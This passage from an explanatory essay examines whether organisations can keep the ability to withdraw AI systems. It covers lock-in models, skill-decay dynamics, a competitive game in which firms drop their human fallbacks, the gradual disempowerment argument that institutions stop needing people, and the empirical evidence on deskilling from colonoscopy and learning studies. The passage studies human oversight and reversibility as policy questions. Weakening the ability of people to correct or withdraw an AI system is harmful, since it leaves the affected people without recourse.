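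Comparing an exit with a trouble-free deployment also overstates its waste, because the comparison ignores that an exit can make a riskier system worth adopting. The invented system is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below about 23% without an exit, or about 53% with one. At a 40% chance, a cautious organisation with no exit would reject the system and gain nothing, while one that had paid for an exit could expect to gain 6.

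### Who pays and who decides

Genus and Stirling think Collingridge said too little about power. He wanted people who are usually left out of decisions about technology to take part in them. But he did not explain how to identify the people a technology would affect, or how they could influence a decision against stronger interests.

The option-value calculation has a similar gap because it adds gains and losses as if they all fell on one party. Suppose that of the 85 the exit would save, 80 would go to claimants and only 5 to the office. The exit would still be worth 17 overall, but only 1 to the office, so the office would not spend 6 on it. The Dutch childcare case had this kind of imbalance.

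One response is to make the organisation bear more of the harm, through fines or compensation. Even a small share may have some effect. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation starts investing in human skill once it bears about 6% of the harm from errors, or about 3% if interruptions tend to last. That first investment may still be far too small to protect the people who bear the rest of the harm. Regulators can also directly require organisations to have a way to stop using the AI.

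The people who bear the harm also need a way to get the system withdrawn. Collingridge later argued that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, asks instead whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the authority to demand a response and carry out the correction. Tran calls this authoritative corrigibility and distinguishes it from having a workable alternative to switch to. A regulator can have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. A government may have the legal right to leave a cloud provider but be unable to do so without interrupting an essential service.

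For the benefits office, this means deciding before the system goes live who can order its withdrawal, and giving claimants and caseworkers a way to send that person evidence. Someone also has to defend the fallback's budget every year. The longer the AI system runs without trouble, the harder it will be to explain why the office still pays people to practise deciding claims without it.

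## The view that dependence will outrun any plan for removal

The most pessimistic view of withdrawal is that convenience and competition will defeat any plan that one organisation makes alone. The benefits office could write a good exit plan and still lose the ability to carry it out, because its caseworkers would always have an easier method than deciding claims by hand. A private company would also face rivals that had stopped paying for a fallback. The case for this view draws on a 1989 economic model, recent mathematical models of skill, and a 2025 paper about how people could gradually lose influence over the institutions that serve them.

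### A few early choices can settle the outcome

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which two technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time and must choose on arrival. Some prefer one technology and some the other, but each chooses whichever is then worth more to them, including the benefits of earlier adoptions.

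Whether benefits offices use AI or rely on trained caseworkers, the method could improve as more offices adopt it. Each office that uses AI gives the supplier more experience and software firms more reason to build products around the system. Offices that rely on trained caseworkers help keep training courses open and add to the supply of experienced recruits.

Suppose an office gets a benefit of 10 from the method it prefers and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every earlier office that chose the same method. Of the ten offices that have to choose, six prefer caseworkers and four prefer AI, but three of those four happen to choose first.

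| Order | Prefers | Value of AI | Value of caseworkers | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | AI | 10 | 8 | AI |
| 2nd | AI | 11 | 8 | AI |
| 3rd | AI | 12 | 8 | AI |
| 4th | Caseworkers | 11 | 10 | AI |
| 5th | Caseworkers | 12 | 10 | AI |
| 10th | Caseworkers | 17 | 10 | AI |

All ten offices end up with AI, although most of them preferred caseworkers. If three offices that preferred caseworkers had chosen first, all ten would have employed caseworkers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats one technology's lead over the other as a random walk that stops once the lead is big enough. If the two kinds of office are equally common and keep arriving at random, one method is certain to win eventually. With the numbers above, being chosen first raises a method's chance of winning from a half to two-thirds, provided offices follow their own preference when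 the two values are equal.

The result also becomes more expensive to reverse. After ten adoptions of AI, the next office that prefers caseworkers gets 18 from AI and 10 from caseworkers, so it would need a subsidy of more than 8 to choose caseworkers. After twenty adoptions, it would need more than 18. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the article, Arthur (1983) concluded that small subsidies cannot revive the losing technology, while large ones can drive out the winner. An exit plan with a fixed budget is like the small subsidy.

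The winning technology may not be the better one. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example from Arthur in which one technology is worth 10 to its first adopter and 19 after 90 adoptions. The other is worth 4 at first but would be worth 31 after the same number. Everyone chooses the first, so the second never gets the adoptions that would raise its value.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets can often avoid this mistake, because the owner of the better technology could sell it at a loss to early customers and make the money back later. Puffert replies that people often can't tell which technology will turn out better. AI adds another difficulty. An AI company can sell below cost to win customers, but nobody owns the practice of employing trained caseworkers, so nobody stands to profit from subsidising it.

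Arthur's result depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. He found that both technologies can survive if those benefits level off. A training course may need only a few dozen students a year to stay open, in which case a small group of offices could keep using the manual method while everyone else used AI.

### Less practice leads to more reliance

A similar process can take place in a single worker. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces a stream of similar tasks, does some alone and hands the rest to AI. The person's skill, *s*, and reliance, *p* (the share of tasks that go to the AI), change over time, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's skill, *a*, stays fixed. The expected error on a task is (1 − *s*)² if the person does it and (1 − *a*)² if the AI does.

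change in skill = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *d p s*]

change in reliance = *k p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, doing tasks alone raises a person's skill, especially when they have much left to learn, and handing tasks to the AI lowers it. The number *d* sets how quickly skill fades. In the second equation, reliance rises when the AI's errors are smaller than the person's and falls when they are larger, at a speed set by *k*. The terms in front of the brackets keep both skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

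If an employer fixed the share of tasks that go to the AI, skill would settle at a single level, whatever level it started at. With *d* at 2, a worker who always hands over half the tasks ends up with a third of full skill. But if workers adjust their own reliance, they either reach full skill and stop using the AI, or lose all their skill and use it for everything.

Small differences at the start can decide which outcome a worker reaches. With the paper's default settings (*a* = 0.5, *d* = 2, *k* = 3), a worker with a skill of 0.4 who begins by handing over 20% of tasks to AI eventually reaches full skill, while one who begins at 30% loses all skill. The figures below come from solving the equations numerically for the second worker, with time in arbitrary units. The last column is for someone with the same initial skill who never uses AI.

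| Time | Skill | Share of tasks given to AI | Average error | Average error without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 47% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 78% | 0.31 | 0.03 |

The AI user makes fewer errors at first and even gains a little skill. But the person working without AI practises on every task and soon overtakes them. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will, after some finite time, perform worse with it than they would have without it. The gap then shrinks towards zero for those who regain full skill, but it is permanent for those who lose their skill.

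They also prove that with a better AI, more combinations of initial skill and reliance lead to the bad ending. In their simulations, a better AI can also greatly delay the point at which the user falls behind. A manager who tracked only the quality of the work would see good results for longer while the fallback was disappearing.

The theorem on performance rests on the strong assumption that enough practice makes anyone perfect while the AI stays imperfect. In work where even experienced people would never match the AI, using it doesn't necessarily make results worse. But workers would still lose the ability to do the job without it, which they would need if the AI were withdrawn.

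In the model, the two endings appear only when workers set their own reliance, so an employer could also step in and limit it. With *d* at 2, a rule limiting AI to 20% of tasks would hold skill at two-thirds of its maximum. This model alone therefore does not show that a plan for removal must fail, although the plan would fail if the employer had reasons to relax the rule.

James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business study one such reason in a working paper, *Use It or Slowly Lose It*, and Shumsky and Taylor explain it in the school's *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. In the paper, workers may earn bonuses for good output but don't bear the full cost of errors, so they are tempted to pass on the AI's answers unchecked. The firm has to pay them extra to stay attentive. Workers check an obviously bad AI anyway, and a perfect AI makes no errors to catch,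 so keeping them attentive is hardest when the AI is usually but not always right. At that level of accuracy, a better AI can reduce the firm's profits, because workers become more tempted to stop checking and the firm has to pay them more to continue.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, workers can lose their skill without any such conflict with their employer, because they choose whatever performs better today. The risk of losing skill also keeps growing as the AI improves. Shumsky and Taylor, who are mainly concerned with whether someone catches the AI's mistakes, see little danger once it is perfectly reliable. But a supplier can withdraw even a system that makes no mistakes, and the organisation would then need the skills it had sensibly let go.

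Shumsky adds that making a skill easier to relearn can make people less vigilant, since they expect to catch up later. An exit plan that promises quick retraining could have the same effect. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) find that more AI help can lower long-run productivity even without a conflict between worker and employer, because people put in less effort and so build less skill.

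### Rivals can gain by dropping their fallbacks

An employer who understood all this might still give up the fallback because of competition. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year using AI with a fallback that costs 4. A firm that drops its fallback saves the 4 but has a one-in-ten chance each year of an AI failure that costs it an extra 60, or 6 a year on average, so the fallback is worth keeping. But if only one firm drops its fallback, it can cut prices and take business worth 5 from the other. The first number in each cell is the firm's profit and the second is its rival's.

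| | Rival keeps fallback | Rival drops fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps fallback | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| Firm drops fallback | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

If the rival keeps its fallback, the firm earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops its fallback, the firm earns 8 by dropping its own and 5 by keeping it. Each firm earns 3 more by dropping its fallback whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 8 instead of the 10 they would earn if both kept it. Neither has misjudged the risk, and better information about AI failures would not change their decision.

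The trap exists only if going without a fallback costs between 4 and 9 a year on average. Below 4, both firms would be right to drop it, and above 9, neither would drop it even to win customers. The table leaves out the possibility that a firm with a fallback could serve its rival's customers when an AI system they both use goes down. If that prospect were worth more than 3 a year, the firm would keep its fallback even after its rival had dropped one. Rare and very costly failures are the most worrying case, because a manager who expects to leave in three years may not count them at all.

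In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to companies that let AI decide. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", which resembles Collingridge's hedging circle. Firms stop training staff for tasks they expect AI to take over, and students stop learning those tasks, so the skills may start to disappear before AI is good enough to replace them.

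Their main claim is that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because governments and companies need people to work, pay taxes and fight. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI companies. Officials and soldiers can also refuse an order, and a government that replaced them with AI would lose that check. As institutions stop needing people, they have less reason to look after them, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

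Withdrawal would then become politically as well as practically difficult. The people who wanted a system removed might no longer be able to strike or withhold taxes effectively, and the companies that profited from it would have more money for lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution can reliably rescue another. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs to AI, for example, they would depend on its goodwill while having less to offer in return.

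The argument from competition applies less to a benefits office than to a firm, because the office has no rival trying to win its claimants. A finance ministry may still want savings, and Kulveit and colleagues list lower administrative costs among the reasons for governments to automate. But the ministry can pay for a fallback without losing business to anyone, which neither firm in the table can do.

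### Limit AI beforehand or bind everyone

People who accept this case can't rely much on exit plans that organisations write for themselves. One alternative is to limit deployment before dependence develops. A government could cap the share of claims that AI decides, or forbid an agency from laying off caseworkers until it had worked without the system for a week. In Arthur's model, an early limit is much easier than a late reversal. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, early practice can put a worker on the path to full skill. But an early limit runs into the Collingridge dilemma, since nobody would yet know whether the system was harmful.

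The other option is to bind all the competitors at once. Suppose a regulator fined each firm in the table 4 a year for having no fallback. If its rival kept a fallback, a firm would earn 10 by keeping its own and 9 by dropping it. If its rival had none, the firm would earn 5 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. Both firms would therefore keep their fallbacks and avoid the fine, and each would earn 10 instead of the 8 it earns without the rule. However, the regulator would need to distinguish a working fallback from one that exists only on paper.

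Kulveit and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may do alone, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect these measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt a rule, the others may become richer and more powerful. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, although they think it is still possible to intervene.

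Regulators already make competitors share the cost of other safety measures, so the two-firm trap is a familiar kind of problem. These rules work best where one authority oversees all the competitors, such as hospitals or banks in a single country, and less well where customers can easily buy from abroad. This version of the pessimistic view therefore seems more plausible for software companies and armies than for a national benefits system.

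### Models and measurements

None of this mathematics measures how fast real workers lose skill or how much real firms gain by dropping a fallback. Huang and Vishnoi say their model describes general patterns and is not a calibrated account of human behaviour. The result is also severe partly because of the equations they chose, in which a worker who hands every task to the AI eventually has no skill left. When they let people learn from the AI's answers, the bad outcome still appeared, but those people kept some skill.

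Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built another model of this type in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. They call irreversible mental decline from AI a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question, because most studies have covered only short periods.

Such models can still be useful if they make testable predictions. Huang and Vishnoi propose recording how many tasks people hand over to AI and occasionally testing them without it. Researchers could use this data to estimate the boundary between the two endings and check whether people on opposite sides of it drift apart. If most people settled at moderate skill and moderate reliance, the model would be wrong about the split between two endings, which is the feature that matters most here.

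### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse. Jedlička argues that they treat the public as onlookers and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also objects that their paper assumes AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, the European Union and China have very different laws and institutions.

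The objection about uneven adoption matters for withdrawal because a country that had let its caseworkers go could look for teachers in one that had kept them. Resistance is harder to assess. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived, and expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to organise to defend it. A strike could also win rules on pay or credit without preserving anyone's ability to work without AI.

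Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They mention strikes, boycotts and protests, but expect them to become less effective as employers replace strikers with AI and governments use AI to detect unrest early. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Resistance could work while employers and governments still need the people resisting, and the 2025 paper gives no date for when that need would end.

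Other critics accept that the competitive pressures are real but expect a few people to end up with the power, rather than nobody. Everyone else would still be unable to get a harmful system withdrawn. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up post, discusses ways readers avoid the argument, including the hope that future AI systems with good aims will solve the problem. As a plan for withdrawal, this is circular, because the AI that was supposed to help might be the one that needs to be withdrawn.

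People have also replaced entrenched technologies. Before the Civil War, American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges, or distances between the rails, and Jedlička notes that a single standard later replaced them. In Britain, Parliament set a standard gauge with the Gauge Act of 1846. Puffert explains that a railway gained little by changing gauge alone, because its trains had to fit its neighbours' track.

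The British case supports binding everyone at once, and both cases show that lock-in can end. But the railways were replacing one gauge with another. They still had engineers who knew how to lay track, and they never had to move passengers without trains.

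## Whether people keep the skills to work without AI

The three views differ in what they assume about skill loss. If skills fade slowly, organisations have time to notice and respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If skills fade quickly but practice preserves them, an exit plan has to include funding for practice. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, workers who set their own level of AI use can lose the skill altogether.

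To find out which assumption is closest to the truth, researchers have to test people without the AI, because a good result with it could come from the person or the software. They also need to distinguish losing a skill (deskilling) from never learning it (never-skilling). A study of students learning something new can't show whether experienced caseworkers forget how to decide claims. The effects of using a chatbot for 15 minutes may also differ from those of using one for five years.

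### How fast unused skills fade

People lost skills through disuse long before AI. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review by Tatel and Ackerman, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedures with a physical component. Each result compares how well people performed after learning a skill with how well they performed after a period without using it. Because the tests used different scoring systems, the review expresses each change as an effect size, written *d*:

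*d* = (average score after the break − average score before it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1 means that the average person after the break scores only as high as someone who outscored 16% of the group before the break.

Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. Over a year, that is a drop of about 0.96 standard deviations in accuracy, which would take an average performer down to roughly the 17th percentile, and 0.72 in speed, which would take them to roughly the 24th. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

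In an earlier review, the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) estimated a loss of up to *d* = −1.4 after a year or more of disuse, enough to move an average performer down to the 8th percentile. At Tatel and Ackerman's rate for accuracy, a loss that large would take nearly a year and a half. Tatel and Ackerman's newer estimate is probably the better guide, because earlier reviews drew on far fewer studies, most of which covered only short breaks.

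If people's accuracy without AI fades faster than their speed, the loss of skill will be hard to spot. A manager notices slow work immediately, but mistakes may take months to surface.

These rates may not apply to office work. Deciding a benefit claim takes hardly any physical skill, and a caseworker who checks an AI system's decisions still gets some practice, whereas the people in these studies had stopped practicing completely. Tatel and Ackerman list occasional practice among the things that may change how fast a skill fades.

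### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The best evidence on whether experienced workers keep their skills comes from colonoscopy, because clinics routinely record how often doctors find growths. AI software analyses the video during the examination and marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers usually measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

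The colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to a summary by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those performed without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

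Other results from the same study are less alarming. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Doctors found cancer in six patients before the software was introduced and in eight afterwards.

The two percentages come from before and after the software arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. Some papers nonetheless present the fall as the result of a randomised comparison. For example, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, write that colonoscopies "were randomly assigned to be conducted with or without AI assistance". Once the software had arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, but patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period.

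A heavier workload is one possible explanation for the apparent loss of skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

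The colonoscopies that doctors performed with AI also point to a cause besides lost skill. Healthcare in Europe reported a detection rate of 25.3% for these (186 of 734), lower than the same doctors had achieved earlier without AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If lost skill were the whole explanation, AI should have made up for much of the loss when it was in use. A busier schedule would have lowered detection both with and without AI.

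The later patients also included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so this change should have raised detection slightly. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and age. However, they said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter, in their reply to letters from doctors, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025).

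Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, also worked on a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 13 doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had performed more. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

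| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on and made no significant difference to the others. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Of the 13 doctors, six ended with lower detection rates, five with higher rates and two with about the same rates as before.

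The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23% to about 31%, which is compatible with either a fall or a rise. It also overlaps with the interval from the Polish study, so a modest loss of skill would fit both. The less experienced doctors are even harder to judge because they were still learning, and by the third phase they had on average 17 months more experience than in the first. They might have improved more without AI, but the trial had no comparison group to test this. Three of them also performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

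Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss is real but disappears once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, makes that less likely. It followed a hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, even though the hospital used AI in the other rooms throughout. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived were still good at finding them without it.

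Doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. Even so, a drop of a fifth within three months now looks like a poor estimate of the usual loss. The loss used for the invented benefits office is that large, so it is better treated as a pessimistic case.

### A few minutes with AI

In experiments, researchers choose at random who gets AI, which keeps other changes from skewing the comparison. They then take the AI away and test everyone. In the table, *d* compares people who had AI with people who never did, rather than the same people before and after a break.

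| Experiment | People analysed | Test score after using AI | Test score without AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*: a new programming tool | 52 | 50% | 67% | −0.74 |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues: fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
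| Liu and colleagues: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

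The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to leave out using a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

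These results probably show that people tried less hard after using AI. They don't measure deskilling in the usual sense, because people don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. In the first experiment, those who had used AI skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the second, the difference was too small to be significant, and in the reading experiment the figures were 8% and 1%. Participants' pay didn't depend on right answers, and employees with a supervisor and a deadline would have more reason to persist. But an organisation withdrawing an AI system might still find that staff who know how to do a job have become less willing to work through the hard parts.

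After the AI was removed, people who had asked it for direct answers did worst, solving 65% of the test problems on fractions. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who were never offered AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who had access and said they didn't use it solved 89%. Not using the AI can't explain why they did better than people who were never offered it, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of those who asked only for hints, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

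A longer experiment found weaker effects. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone, then spent 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then worked alone again. Each request to the AI revealed one object's correct place and cost the participant part of a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to cheap AI, more expensive AI or no AI.

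Almost everyone improved, including those who used AI. Between the first and last phases, people without AI gained 1.95 correct placements a minute, those with expensive AI gained 1.66, and those with cheap AI gained 1.32. One would expect this order if AI slowed learning, but the difference between people without AI and those with cheap AI is statistically significant only under a looser threshold than researchers normally use. All three groups were about equally accurate in the end, though people who had had cheap AI took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI.

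The averages may understate the effect on people who relied on AI, because 33 of the 82 people with access never asked for help. Among all participants, those who spent more time thinking before asking improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. Here too, people chose how long to think, so their motivation may explain some of the difference in improvement.

Wu and colleagues also found that people did worse later without AI than their results with it suggested. The benefits office therefore can't tell from its current figures how much work its caseworkers would get through without the system. It would have to switch the system off for some of them and count the claims they process.

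### Learning a job with AI

Shen and Tamkin's experiment is about never-skilling, since none of the participants already knew Trio, the library of ready-made code they had to use. The 52 mostly junior programmers completed two tasks with it and then took a quiz. Half could use an AI assistant during the tasks. Press reports described this group's quiz scores as 17% lower, but Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score. Engineer's Codex adds that the AI group typically finished the tasks in about 19.5 minutes and the others in 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

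The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need both to check an AI's work and to work without it. Some people still learned a good deal with AI. InfoQ (2026) reported that those who used it to ask about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%. People took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it measured what they had picked up in one session and is weak evidence of what they would know after a year in the job.

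School pupils show a similar pattern over a longer period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary version of ChatGPT got 48% higher grades in practice sessions but 17% lower grades in an exam without AI. Pupils with an AI tutor that gave hints also did better in practice, and they did no worse in the exam. Because the researchers chose which pupils got which kind of AI, this is much better evidence for hints than the fractions experiment.

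Experienced professionals can have trouble too when the task is new to them. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did data science tasks. Those with AI performed better but were less able to answer technical questions about the tasks afterwards. They were also more confident in the AI and worse at recognising what it couldn't do.

But people who have used AI sometimes do better when they later work without it. In a University of Minnesota trial, upper-year law students who used AI at the start of a project performed better later, when they had to work without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. They had used AI to summarise legal materials and then had to apply the rules themselves, so it may have taken over the part that taught them least. However, the trial had no group without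 any AI. It compared about 100 students who used AI either from the outset or only for final editing, according to Midwest Frontier AI.

A larger effect appeared among practising lawyers. David Autor and colleagues gave patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months and then set them a task without it. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports a sample of 133 lawyers from 11 firms. Senior lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on the unaided task than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but Yao reports that their scores were more often either poor or good. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

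Call-centre workers also kept some of their gains. Yao cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on a company whose AI assistant had outages. During the outages, workers who had been using it still handled customer chats faster than they did before they had it, presumably because they had learned some of its better answers.

If this pattern held at the benefits office, experienced caseworkers could use AI for months without their skills getting noticeably worse, and might even improve. The risk is greater for new recruits, some of whom might learn almost nothing. Their average skill could hide this because a few fast learners would raise it, and fast and slow learners alike would make equally good decisions while the AI was running.

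### Years of automation

Yao's own study covers a much longer period than these experiments. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for signs of it in users' practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with more of these signs improved more slowly. Those one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain.

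That association did not appear clearly among users who also took part in two elite contests where AI is banned and competitors are supervised in person. Among recent entrants to one of them, those whose practice had moved further towards the AI pattern did slightly better, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and kept out people who had let AI do their practice for them.

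The measure is ambiguous because good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt. The people in the study chose how to practise, so Yao can't show that AI caused anyone to improve more slowly. But if the 6% figure is roughly right, ordinary AI use over several years has slowed learning much less than the short experiments might suggest.

Pilots have worked with automation for far longer. In their reply about the colonoscopy study, Budzyń and colleagues cite research by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual flying, the kind of deskilling Bainbridge predicted. Flying is a physical skill, so Tatel and Ackerman's rates should fit it better than office work. The Finnish accountants who lost their software after more than a decade of using it had also forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

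These older cases suggest that long reliance on automation can wear down skills people once had, even if three months or three years of AI use has little visible effect. They are weaker evidence about how much of the loss automation caused, because researchers can't assign careers at random. Someone who has used an automated system for ten years is also ten years older and may have changed jobs within the organisation.

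Little of the evidence on modern AI covers a period this long, partly because the technology is new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points to another reason, which is that experiments can measure what people learn only in small groups, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they have learned. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

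Studies lasting several weeks have a similar weakness. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes research by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy on new items, tested just after they had used AI, declined from week to week. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the decline might have been caused by harder items or boredom. An earlier experiment by Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it, with no later loss of skill and no lasting benefit.

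### How quickly skill comes back

A loss of skill matters less if people recover it quickly. The benefits office's 30 remaining caseworkers could just cover its 300 urgent claims at their old pace of 10 claims a day each, but without AI they start at 8. Suppose their pace then rises steadily back to 10.

| Time to recover | Urgent claims waiting by then | Wait for a new urgent claim |
|---|---|---|
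| 20 working days | 600 | 2 days |
| 50 working days | 1,500 | 5 days |
| 100 working days | 3,000 | 10 days |

The office could stay within its five-day limit for urgent claims if recovery took no more than 50 working days. It would still need extra help to clear the backlog, but it could safely switch the system off without first hiring eight people.

None of these studies measures how long such a recovery takes. The Norwegian trial comes closest, because it tested doctors after the AI was removed. But it never tested them without AI during the months they were using it, so it can't show whether they lost any skill and then regained it.

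The trial's averages could also have hidden a brief loss of skill. The six experienced doctors performed about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase. Suppose a doctor who normally found polyps in 28% of patients found them in only 20% of the first 30 after the AI was removed, and then returned to normal. The doctor's average for the whole phase would be 26.6%, too close to 28% for a trial of this size to detect the difference, even though the first 30 patients would have had noticeably worse examinations.

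Tatel and Ackerman warn of the same difficulty in research on skill decay. Every attempt at a test is also practice, so a long test mixes what people remembered with what they relearned while taking it. A short test better measures how people would perform on their first day without AI, and several short tests over the following weeks would show how they recover. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

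An employer could run the missing study by randomly choosing some experienced staff to stop using AI, then giving them a short test on the first day, after a week and after a month. A second group of staff who already work without AI would have to continue doing so, to show how much people improve or decline anyway. Few organisations still have such a group, and fewer will as adoption spreads.

Recovery times apply only to people who once had the skill. If 10 of the office's caseworkers had never learned to decide a claim alone, they would need the same training as new recruits, which takes four months (about 84 working days), well past the ten-week limit. Starting from 160 claims a day, the office would pass its five-day limit after about two weeks.

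## Whether work continues when automation is switched off

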